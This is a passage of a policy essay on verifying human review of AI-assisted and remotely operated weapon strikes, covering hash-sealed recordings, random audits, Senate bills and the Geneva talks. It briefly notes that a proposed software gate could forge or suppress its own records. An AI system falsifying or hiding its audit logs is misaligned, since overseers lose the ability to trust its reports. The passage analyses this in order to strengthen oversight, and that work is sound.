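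Altmann proposes that a treaty body register every remotely operated weapon. Its inspectors would visit periodically to check the boxes that seal the recordings and download the hash codes, or they could download the codes remotely over a secure channel. Months later, though probably not much more than a year, the treaty body would ask for selected recordings and run each one through the same hash function. If the new code matches the stored one, nobody has altered the recording since the box sealed it.

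The drone does not need the console's code in order to fire, so the scheme can expose an autonomous attack but not prevent one.

### What a hash can show

In the worked log, the reviewer approved target T-417 at 14:20:30. A toy hash multiplies the first digit of that time by 1, the second by 2 and so on, then adds the results to get a code of 30 (1 + 8 + 6 + 0 + 15 + 0). If somebody later changes the entry to 14:25:30, the sum becomes 50 and no longer matches the stored code. But 14:21:11 also gives 30, so a forger could add 41 seconds to the review and the code would still match.

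Cryptographic hash functions make it practically impossible to find a different file with the same code. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. The code for "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the code for "Hello" begins 185f8db3, although the stored words differ by only one bit.

Nobody can reconstruct a video from its code, but short text entries are easier to guess. Someone who knew the wording of an approval entry could calculate the code for each of the 86,400 seconds in a day and see which one matched. To prevent this, the software can add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and the state can keep that number with the record.

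The scheme seals only a short period around the order to fire. In the worked log, this would cover the crew's last moments before 15:04:06 but not the reviewer's approval of the target, made 44 minutes earlier on another screen. To cover the approval too, the software could seal each entry when it is recorded, using the previous entry's code to calculate the new one. Changing the 14:20:30 entry would then change every later code.

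The unit would regularly send the latest code to an outsider, after which it could not rewrite earlier entries undetected. After the Kabul strike, several officials knew of possible civilian casualties within 20 minutes, so a unit that sent its codes once a day could have had hours to rewrite the entries made since the last one. Sending a code with every approval would be safer.

*Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a similar log for a US program that certifies cloud services for government use. The log links each human approval to the evidence behind it, and independent assessors can replay the sequence. The software combines the entries' codes in pairs, then repeats this with the results until one code remains. An assessor can check one entry out of eight using only that entry and three codes, or one out of 1,000 using that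 entry and about ten codes.

This would help a state reveal selected details of an attack and keep the rest secret, as Gubrud and Altmann want. A single hash over the whole recording would not allow that, because the treaty body would need the whole recording to recalculate the hash.

### Checking a random sample

The treaty body probably would not have time to examine every attack, so Altmann suggests choosing recordings at random or when there are doubts about an attack. If 5 percent of a state's attacks break the rule, each randomly chosen record has a 95 percent chance of containing no violation. The chance that 50 such records all contain none is 0.95 to the 50th power, or about 8 percent, so the sample has about a 92 percent chance of including at least one violation.

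| Share of attacks that break the rule | 20 records | 50 records | 100 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 64% | 92% | 99% |
| 1 percent | 18% | 39% | 63% |

The total number of attacks hardly affects these figures as long as it is much larger than the sample, so checking a long war need not take much more work than checking a short one. But the examiners also have to recognize the violations in their sample. If they recognize only half, the 92 percent falls to about 72 percent.

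Random checks can reveal a common practice but are likely to miss a single bad strike. If one of 2,000 attacks broke the rule, a random sample of 50 would include it only 2.5 percent of the time. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, finding no violations in 50 records rules out only violation rates above about 6 percent. US forces struck 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran war, and 6 percent of those would be 120.

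The state must hand over the codes before it learns which recordings the treaty body will request. The treaty body should also count a missing recording as a violation unless the state can prove otherwise, because without this rule the state could get rid of incriminating recordings and claim to have lost them.

### Sealed records can be false or missing

A matching hash proves that a record has not changed since the software sealed it, but not that the record was accurate. If the Baghuz unit did enter a false reason for its strike, sealing that entry a second later would only have preserved the false reason. Investigators would still have to compare it with video, radio traffic and other records that the unit did not control.

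The seal also provides little evidence about the operator. A physical key shows whose credentials were used but not who used them, and an approval given without real review would leave the same sealed record as a careful one.

A state could also leave an attack unrecorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which concerns rules on developing and deploying large-scale AI, points out that a cheater will choose whichever check is least likely to catch them. If sampling would expose a false recording 92 percent of the time but an unrecorded attack would be discovered only 10 percent of the time, a cheater would leave the attack unrecorded and have a 10 percent chance of being caught.

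Counting munitions would make unrecorded attacks harder to hide. Suppose a base started the month with 500 missiles and ended it with 430, after firing ten in training and losing five in crashes. The other 55 missiles used should all appear in attack records, so if the records account for only 52, the state has three missiles to explain. The stock figures also come from the state, but falsifying them would require more people to cooperate and more documents to match.

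Evidence on the ground could also reveal a missing record. If witnesses report an explosion at a certain time and the treaty body holds no code from around then, it can ask the state why. However, a code does not show where the attack took place, so the state could respond with the recording of a different strike from the same minute. Comparing the video with satellite images of the site should expose the substitution.

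### Expendable weapons, lost links and swarms

Many drones now destroy themselves on impact, along with any glass box they carry. Altmann proposes that these drones send their data to the control station just before the attack, and that the station compute both hashes. This saves the data but weakens the check, because both hashes then come from the same place. The scale is also daunting, since Ukraine and Russia have both built and fielded more than a million drones, according to Kallenborn's *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (2025). Altmann acknowledges that the rules for self-destroying weapons still need to be worked out.

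Jamming can cut the radio link before the console's code reaches the weapon. A weapon without a code may have fired by itself, or it may have carried out a lawful order and then lost contact. The console could send a code with the order, which would distinguish these possibilities when the link failed afterwards, but this code would not cover the end of the recording.

Some weapons have autonomous functions for when the communication link is lost, and *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that these let people plan for that in advance. The recording would show a human choice of target if an operator chose a particular ship before losing contact, but not if the operator told the weapon to attack any warship it found in an area. The ban that Gubrud and Altmann propose would forbid the second kind of attack.

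A swarm makes it hard to tell how many decisions people made. One order might send 100 drones against a column of trucks, and the recording would have to show whether the operator chose each truck or only the column. Altmann suggests looking for more independent groups of drones than the available operators could have controlled. If 100 drones hit 100 separate trucks within a minute and the state produces recordings from ten consoles, each operator would have had to choose a target every six seconds. Kallenborn cautions that drones following preset GPS routes can produce a similar effect without choosing any targets. He thinks drones' adapting to outside events may be a useful clue.

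Swarms could help preserve their own records. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), a project unrelated to weapons, the robots jointly maintain a blockchain, a ledger copied across many machines in which each block contains the hash of the previous one. If armed drones did this, the surviving drones would still hold entries from destroyed ones. But all the copies would belong to the same state, so an outsider would still have to collect the hashes.

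### Defenses that fire without an order

The rule that the console's time stamp must come first cannot apply to a weapon that fires without an order. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, searches for incoming threats, evaluates them and fires without operator input during the engagement (Sari, 2026). Gubrud and Altmann would exempt such defenses if they protect people from missiles or shells that arrive too fast for a human to respond. They would require a person to supervise the system, which would have to wait for a human decision as long as safety allowed and could never fire at people.

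They would still fit glass boxes to these weapons. The records could show who was supervising, when someone switched on automatic mode, and whether the target was flying toward the ship. Altmann said in 2024 that further investigation was needed into how to include these systems.

The wording of the exemption may matter more than the records. ICRAC's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, written two years after the original proposal, would also allow exceptions for "other, pragmatic reasons". A government could use that phrase to exempt almost any weapon.

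### Rival designs

Altmann called for simulations, hardware tests in cooperation with states, and a systematic study of cheating. As of December 2026, no laboratory or government appears to have published any of these for the scheme. Researchers have proposed other designs, both earlier and later, and most rely less on the state's own recordings.

Kallenborn proposes examining drones that crash or fail to explode. They may contain flight logs, images and video, and a drone with no means of receiving remote commands probably operated autonomously. Investigators could do this without the owner's permission, but some military drones encrypt their data or destroy themselves to prevent it. An examination could show how a drone was able to attack, but not whether anyone reviewed its target.

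CSET's *AI Verification* proposes that inspectors check which parts of a weapon contain AI chips and what those chips control, then use anti-tamper techniques to protect the approved software from changes. This partly answers Altmann's worry about a software switch. It would be less useful for decision-support systems, because a person already orders the strike and the doubt is about how well that person checked.

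Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adding a special processor to AI chips so that a state could prove, for example, that its drones require a human in the loop. They call this military use speculative. A state could stop giving proofs at any moment, and it might replace the chip with an unrestricted one when war began. Even if the chip worked perfectly, an operator could meet the requirement by pressing "approve" without looking.

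Aarne and Petrie's ideas about trust would also be useful for glass boxes, because a public design does not guarantee that a particular box follows it. Rival blocs could each build one of a device's two processors, and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors could also take random devices apart. Aarne and Petrie calculate that testing one device in 1,000 would give a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised ones.

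*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes the most ambitious design. It covers AI agents in general, with a chapter on defense. An officer's orders become machine-readable rules, and a software gate checks each action against them before it is carried out. The gate can block an attack, refer it to a named commander, or require separate officers' systems to agree. It records each decision along with the version of the orders in force. Unlike Gubrud and Altmann's boxes, which record only attacks that took place, this log would also show the attacks that the gate blocked.

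To handle lost links, the design loads limits onto the weapon before launch, restricting it to a fixed area, period and set of target types. The weapon returns its records when contact resumes. Blycha and colleagues illustrate the design with a fictional search-and-rescue drone and leave lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. Simulations of the general design are still under way. They also acknowledge that the gate could forge or suppress its own records, and that the design records an approval given without evaluation but does not prevent it.

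### The secrecy objection

Armed forces have good reasons to keep attack recordings secret, since the recordings could reveal how good their cameras are, how they choose targets and where their intelligence comes from. Gubrud and Altmann reply that the state would keep the recordings and the treaty body would hold only codes. The treaty body would request a recording only once it no longer mattered to the fighting, and the state could reveal selected details rather than the whole recording. Gubrud and Altmann add that a thief who stole the database would find only "strings of gibberish".

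This reply is mostly convincing about the codes, but it does not address the time stamps. A list of time stamps would show how many attacks a state had made and when. If the treaty body collected codes every day, an enemy who broke into its database could follow the pace of a campaign.

The reply is weaker for the recordings, because a unit's position may stop mattering within months, but a camera's resolution or an informant's identity can stay sensitive for decades. The Pentagon classified its full review of the Baghuz strike three years after the attack, so it seems unlikely to send raw video to an international body after one year.

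Cryptography could reduce how much of its records a state has to show inspectors. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes proofs that a hidden record obeys a rule, which an inspector can check without seeing the record. A state might use such proofs to show that an order came before a launch, or that the expected civilian harm was within the officer's authority. But the rule has to be precise enough for a computer to test, which excludes rules such as "the reviewer studied the image properly." The paper also describes using two hash functions together, such as a Russian one and an American one, so that the seal on the record holds as long as either function is secure.

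Altmann considers political will the main obstacle. The treaty body does not exist, and in September 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) was still urging states to adopt a draft text on autonomous weapons. Even if states agree on a treaty, it might not include inspections. Nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight, according to Uppsala University (2026).

A country could start sealing its own records without a treaty. Altmann suggests that, until a treaty exists, a trusted intermediary could hold the codes and confirm that a recording is authentic. A country's own parliament, court or inspector general could do the same without any foreigner seeing the recording.

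If the Dutch F-16 unit had filed a code for its Hawija film on 3 June 2015, the Sorgdrager committee would have had proof that the film existed, instead of having to rely on its sources. When staff found the film in 2025, the committee could have confirmed that it was the same one. But the code could not have replaced a destroyed film, so the intermediary would also have to store an encrypted copy, with someone else holding the key so that neither could open it alone.

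## Proposals to make records a condition of use

The law of war does not list the records an armed force must make when it decides to strike, so a parliament or court may have none to preserve. In 2026 three US senators introduced bills that would require some records. Diplomats in Geneva meanwhile discussed rules for autonomous weapons, and one draft mentioned traceability.

### Three Senate bills

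Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (HALO Act) in the U.S. Senate. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, prioritize, recommend or engage targets. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that a person has selected, although its software may find them, rank them and suggest when to fire. For each of these weapons, the bill would require records of "target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" detailed enough to review compliance after an engagement. The records would also have to cover the designated commander, whom the bill makes accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much AI contributed.

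The invented strike on warehouse T-417 shows that what gets logged depends on how this clause is read. "Target selection data" would presumably include the software's nomination and the images behind it, and "decision logic" the model version and the score of 0.91. The approvals and the refused delay are plainly operator actions. But the software also hid the analyst's note under "More", which is neither selection data nor an operator action, so a contractor could leave the display out of the log and claim to have complied. It could also argue that opening and closing a file is not an "action" and log only the decisions.

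The purpose of the records supports a broader reading. The same section requires operators "to analyze the output" of the system, and a list of approval times would not show whether they had done so. An inspector might conclude that the bill requires nearly everything in the T-417 log. A contractor pricing the work would probably prefer the narrow reading unless the Pentagon ruled it out. The Pentagon could do that through the "concrete, testable requirements" that the bill tells the chief digital and AI officer to write for the department's AI principles, which include traceability.

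Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, uses nearly the same words in the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*. His bill applies to any autonomous weapon "or artificial intelligence capability" that the department operates, which would include decision-support software such as Maven. But the department must comply only "to the maximum extent practicable", so an office could argue that storage or secrecy made it impracticable to save reviewers' screens.

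Kelly's records must also allow a narrower review, of whether the department designed and used the system in a way that "enables" commanders and operators to exercise responsibility. A log showing that the reviewer of T-417 had a working reject button and a civilian-presence layer might be enough, even though the reviewer used neither.

Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, would address record-keeping through software approval. Her *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* lists "high-consequence" uses of AI, including recommending targets for lethal operations. Before the military deploys such an application, an official at or above the rank of under secretary of defense or vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs must determine in writing that it meets a list of requirements. One requirement is "logging, auditability, and record-retention mechanisms" sufficient for oversight, investigation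 and after-action review. But the requirements apply "as appropriate to the application", and the logging requirement does not mention operators. Software that recorded its own output in detail but almost nothing about the reviewer's conduct might pass.

| | Schiff | Kelly | Gillibrand |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to record | Target selection data, decision logic, operator actions | The same, where "relevant" | Not specified beyond "logging" |
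| Qualification | None in the record clause | "To the maximum extent practicable" | "As appropriate to the application" |
| Software that only recommends targets | Probably outside | Covered | Covered expressly |
| Check before use | Secure logging, with wide exemptions | Only for weapons that can attack without supervision | Written approval by a senior official |
| If a system falls short | The Pentagon must stop using it, if it was already in service | No general rule on stopping use | No approval to deploy |

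None of the three provisions on records sets a period for keeping them, a standard for clocks, or a rule on saving what the operator's screen showed. A statute can reasonably omit these details, since they change with the technology, but it has to require somebody to settle them and state what the records must prove. Adding "including the information displayed to the operator and the time spent reviewing it" to any of the three would rule out the least detailed logs.

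### What the exemptions leave out

The HALO Act would also require officials to check, before a weapon enters service, that it provides "secure logging to enable traceability". But semi-autonomous weapons that cannot also operate autonomously would be exempt from this review, as would several kinds of defensive system. The check would therefore apply mainly to weapons that choose their own targets. It would exclude most weapons for which a person approves each target, where the main worry is that the approval is only nominal.

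Semi-autonomous weapons must still meet the record clause, which is in a different section. A later section exempts other systems from that clause too, including any whose sole purpose is to identify potential targets and any that are not weapons. Maven probably does more than identify targets, since it also proposes aircraft and munitions, but it is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, so the Pentagon could reasonably conclude that the clause does not apply. An opposing lawyer could answer that the bill's definition includes weapon systems that cue potential targets to operators, and that Maven becomes part of one when it sends a target straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer. Congress could avoid the argument by naming decision-support software, as Gillibrand does.

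Another exemption covers systems that defend against incoming missiles, shells and drones when there is no time for a person to authorize each shot and nobody is likely to be killed or seriously hurt. Exempting these systems from human authorization makes sense, but there is less reason to exempt them from keeping records, because recording does not delay firing. The Aegis computers on the Vincennes were already storing their signals on tape in 1988.

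Schiff's bill comes closest to making records a condition of use. It would take effect 180 days after becoming law. The defense secretary would then have 180 days to review every covered system in use and tell Congress whether each complies with the sections that contain the record clause, the testing rules and a list of prohibited uses. The Pentagon would have to "immediately cease all use" of any system whose compliance the secretary could not confirm.

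The ban may have a loophole. With the same notice, the secretary must send Congress a plan to fix the system, including any justification for its "continued use" in the meantime. That provision would make little sense if all use had stopped, and a department at war would probably treat it as permission. The bill also relies on the secretary to judge the department's own compliance. After the delay to the Minab report, Congress might want an inspector general to check the secretary's judgment.

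Gillibrand's bill defines deployment as use in real operations, so Maven might need written approval even though it is already in service. But the section on approvals sets no deadline for existing systems.

### The annual defense bill

All three bills went to committee, and none appears to have become law. Congress often adopts measures like these through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defense policy. Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026) reported that the House committee finished its version on 4 June. A Senate committee approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The provisions to compare are sections 1647 and 1653 of the Senate text and section 1524 of the House text.

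The two chambers must agree on a single text before the bill can become law. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, was still urging lawmakers in the fall to include strong safeguards in the final bill. As of early December 2026, it was unclear whether the compromise would require records of operators' actions.

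If a clause survives, its effect will depend mostly on its wording. A clause limited to autonomous weapons would not cover Maven. One that required "auditable" technology could be as weak as the Pentagon's 2020 principle on traceability.

### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. The *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the group of government experts (GGE on LAWS), covers only weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, so it excludes decision-support software. Unless states widened that scope, even an ambitious agreement would not apply to an officer who too quickly approves targets suggested by Maven or Lavender.

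The December 2025 draft did not mention logs, records or traceability. It provided that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate and report incidents that may break the law of war, and should take measures against automation bias. Investigators need evidence, so a duty to keep records might follow from the duty to investigate, but a state could formally comply by setting up an investigative office without keeping records for it to examine.

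At an online consultation in January 2026, some participants complained that language on traceability which states had agreed earlier was missing, according to Acheson (2026) in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, written for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. The July draft included traceability again. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a paragraph of that draft that required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The Red Cross wanted states to keep the paragraph.

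An auditor needs more than traceability of the weapon. A record of why a drone classified a truck as a rocket launcher would satisfy the paragraph, at least on a natural reading, without showing what the person who launched the drone knew about the area or how long they had considered it.

The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether the report kept the traceability paragraph. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Austria's delegate regretted that important paragraphs were gone and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations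 Growing* (2026), judged that the report did not reflect all the progress states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

States disagreed about what they had adopted. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standards and should not be read as requiring constant human control. Russia told the preparatory meeting that existing law already applies in full and that each state should choose its own forms of control.

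The review conference ended on 21 November without agreeing to a proposal by Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries to start negotiating binding rules. States agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker wording. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that people could view it pessimistically.

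A duty to keep records could be easier to negotiate over the next two years than a definition of human control, because it leaves each state free to organize control as it likes. But it would also give outsiders a reason to ask for the records, and states that object to new obligations may dislike that more than a definition.

### A halt, or a minimum time

Some campaigners want more immediate limits, and Human Rights Watch has called for a moratorium. A moratorium is easier to verify than a record requirement because people can see whether a state observes it without reading any logs, at least where the system leaves visible traces. However, a government must decide when to lift it. A government could use records to decide, allowing its military to resume using a system once it had shown inspectors a working log from exercises.

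Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, has proposed a minimum decision window of five seconds. A fixed minimum is easy to build into software and to audit, but five seconds is very short. The officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target would have met it, as would the reviewer of T-417, who had the file open for 30 seconds. At five seconds each, one person could review 2,000 targets in 2 hours and 47 minutes, while US forces took four days to strike that many in Iran.

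A five-second rule could still stop some bad practices. If it applied to each target separately, the commander who approved a list of 12 would have needed at least a minute, but if it applied to each press of the button, five seconds would have been enough. A higher minimum would affect more approvals but could be dangerous in an urgent strike, when the crew may have studied the target for an hour before the nomination reached the screen.

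With any fixed minimum review time, many reviewers would also learn to wait it out, for example by approving at six seconds if the button works after five. Under the HALO Act, testing of a weapon instead "may include" whether operators get enough time to exercise judgment and can reject recommendations. This could produce a sensible minimum for each system, but the word "may" makes the test optional.

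### Should an attack that nobody can audit be lawful?

The case for making records a condition of lawful use starts from the duty, which states already accept, to investigate possible violations of the law of war. Without a record of the operator's review, investigators have to rely on the memory of people with a strong interest in the outcome. Only the state can keep that record, and it can do so at modest cost. The law should therefore not let a state that strikes without one benefit from its own failure to keep evidence.

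This is a good argument for a duty to keep records, but it does not follow that every unrecorded attack is unlawful. Suppose a crew makes careful checks and destroys a column of tanks in an empty desert, a lawful target, without harming any civilians. That night, the disk holding the log fails. Treating the strike as a violation would put it in the same category as bombing a hospital because of a technical fault, and commanders would soon stop taking violations seriously.

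The argument works better as a rule about systems, barring a military from using targeting software that cannot produce an adequate record. UN Regulation 157 takes this approach with cars. A car must have a recorder before it may drive itself, but a faulty recorder does not make an ordinary journey an offense. The three Senate bills also regulate systems and leave the legality of each strike to existing law.

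A missing record could also shift the burden of proof in a family's compensation claim. If the military cannot produce the log of the strike, an assessor could presume that nobody checked for civilians unless the military shows otherwise. This would give units a strong incentive to preserve their logs. The presumption should not apply in a reviewer's criminal trial, because reviewers do not run the server and should not go to prison because someone else lost a file.

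### If the law already assigns responsibility

Russia objects that existing law is enough, and it is largely right about who is responsible. The law of war binds people and states whatever software they use. The UN experts' December draft likewise states that responsibility "cannot be transferred to machines". A commander who orders an unlawful strike is responsible whether or not a log exists.

But a rule on responsibility does not give investigators the facts they need to apply it. In the Vincennes case, they knew who had given the order but still needed the tapes to learn what the airliner had been doing.

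A subtler version of the objection is that, if the duty to investigate already implies a duty to keep evidence, a new rule might suggest that states had no such duty before, and so excuse past failures. Drafters can address this by stating that the rule clarifies existing obligations. Turkey's statement shows that some governments would accept that wording because it would let them say that nothing had changed.

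### Slower crews and broken servers

Logging could take crews little time, though commanders may worry that it will delay them when a target is about to escape. If the software asked for a reason at one target in ten and made every other entry by itself, crews striking 2,000 targets would answer 200 prompts. At 15 seconds each, that is 50 minutes of work shared among all the crews over four days.

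Reviewers may also slow down because they know that someone could read the log. Some of that delay is intended, but it can lead to deaths if a launcher that a crew could have destroyed fires on a town. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be in a working targeting cell. A military could do so by timing its crews in exercises with logging on and off.

Log failures are a harder problem, because if the law forbade strikes whenever logging stopped, an enemy could protect its forces by attacking the log server. The system should therefore store entries on the local machine when the connection drops and send them later. If logging fails completely, a unit could fall back on recorded radio and a written report within a fixed time. Gillibrand's bill has a similar exception for notifying Congress. It would normally require the Pentagon to give 15 days' notice before first deploying a category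 of high-consequence AI, but in extraordinary circumstances would let it report up to 48 hours afterwards, with an explanation. An exception for log failures needs limits, because a unit that preferred the backup procedure could claim frequent server failures in order to use it.

### Who would face prosecution

Officers may fear that a log will lead to their conviction for decisions they made in seconds and in good faith, but it can also clear them. The reviewer who missed the note on T-417 has a much better defense if a record shows that the software hid it.

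The more serious danger is that blame will fall on the wrong rank. Software records a junior analyst's clicks in great detail, while a senior officer's spoken pressure to hurry may leave no trace. The recordings from Uruzgan had the same effect on the drone crew.

The HALO Act would make a designated commander accountable for every engagement, defined as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the system. Read literally, this could be a four-star general, who would answer for thousands of strikes. Spending one minute on each of 2,000 targets would take the general more than 33 hours. The general would have to approve whole classes of engagement instead, which the bill allows, and the record would then name a responsible person who had never looked at the target. It would be more useful to hold responsible the most senior person who actually decided on the target, and to record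 separately who set the pace and the rules.

Kelly's bill would create a central repository of incidents, modeled on aviation safety reporting, to help people learn from mistakes without threatening everyone who makes one. It would include near misses, failures in how people and machines work together, and cases in which the software selected a target against the commander's intent, even if nobody attacked it. The repository would therefore cover bad nominations that reviewers caught, not only strikes that killed someone. Operators could also report concerns without fear of reprisal.

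This protection cannot be complete. If the same log feeds both the repository and a criminal inquiry, reviewers will reasonably assume that prosecutors can read it. A military could let safety staff use logs freely with names removed, and open the named version only when there are credible signs of a violation. Some reviewers would still be nervous, but if nobody could ever be identified, the record would be useless for accountability.

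### Records that only the military can read

Families in Minab or Baghuz are unlikely to trust a log that the Pentagon keeps secret and describes in a press release, and the bills do little to change that. Schiff's bill requires systems that cleared department staff can audit. Kelly's provides for classified briefings to Congress, and Gillibrand's provides for notices and an annual briefing. None of these provisions would give anyone outside the department a right to inspect the log of a particular strike.

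Even a secret log would let the military answer its own questions, such as whether a particular strike used AI. Inspectors general and courts can read classified material, and either could also hold the sealed codes that expose tampering.

A military could publish yearly figures without identifying any target, including how long reviews typically took, what share of approvals came before the reviewer had opened any image, and how many nominations people rejected. Publishing these figures months later would reveal little to an enemy about current operations. A family could not learn from them why their house was bombed, but legislators could use them to help judge whether careful review was normal.

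### A well-documented rubber stamp

Records could also make bad reviews look respectable. A spokesperson could truthfully announce that a trained officer had reviewed each of 2,000 targets and that every approval had a time-stamped, tamper-proof entry, even if each review had lasted five seconds. People would ask how the spokesperson knew this if there were no log, but a log would make the claim sound proven, and a legal requirement to keep records would make it sound official.

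But refusing to keep records would not improve the reviews. Anyone allowed to read the log that supports the spokesperson's claim would also see the five seconds. Whether the record exposes or disguises nominal approval therefore depends on whether someone independent examines it and what they look for.

A law could require that the logs be examined as well as kept. Schiff's bill would do part of this by requiring the Pentagon to send Congress regular reports on significant uses of AI, including an assessment of how effective human oversight had been. But the Pentagon would write the assessment itself, and the bill does not require it to include review times or the results of tests with planted errors. An inspector general could examine a random sample of approvals each year, including those for uneventful strikes, and report how many reviewers had opened the material they needed.

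The law should also limit what a military can claim from a complete log, for example by providing that having a record creates no presumption that the review was adequate or the strike lawful. A commander would then have to defend the decision based on what the record contains, including how many seconds the review took and which warnings were left unopened.
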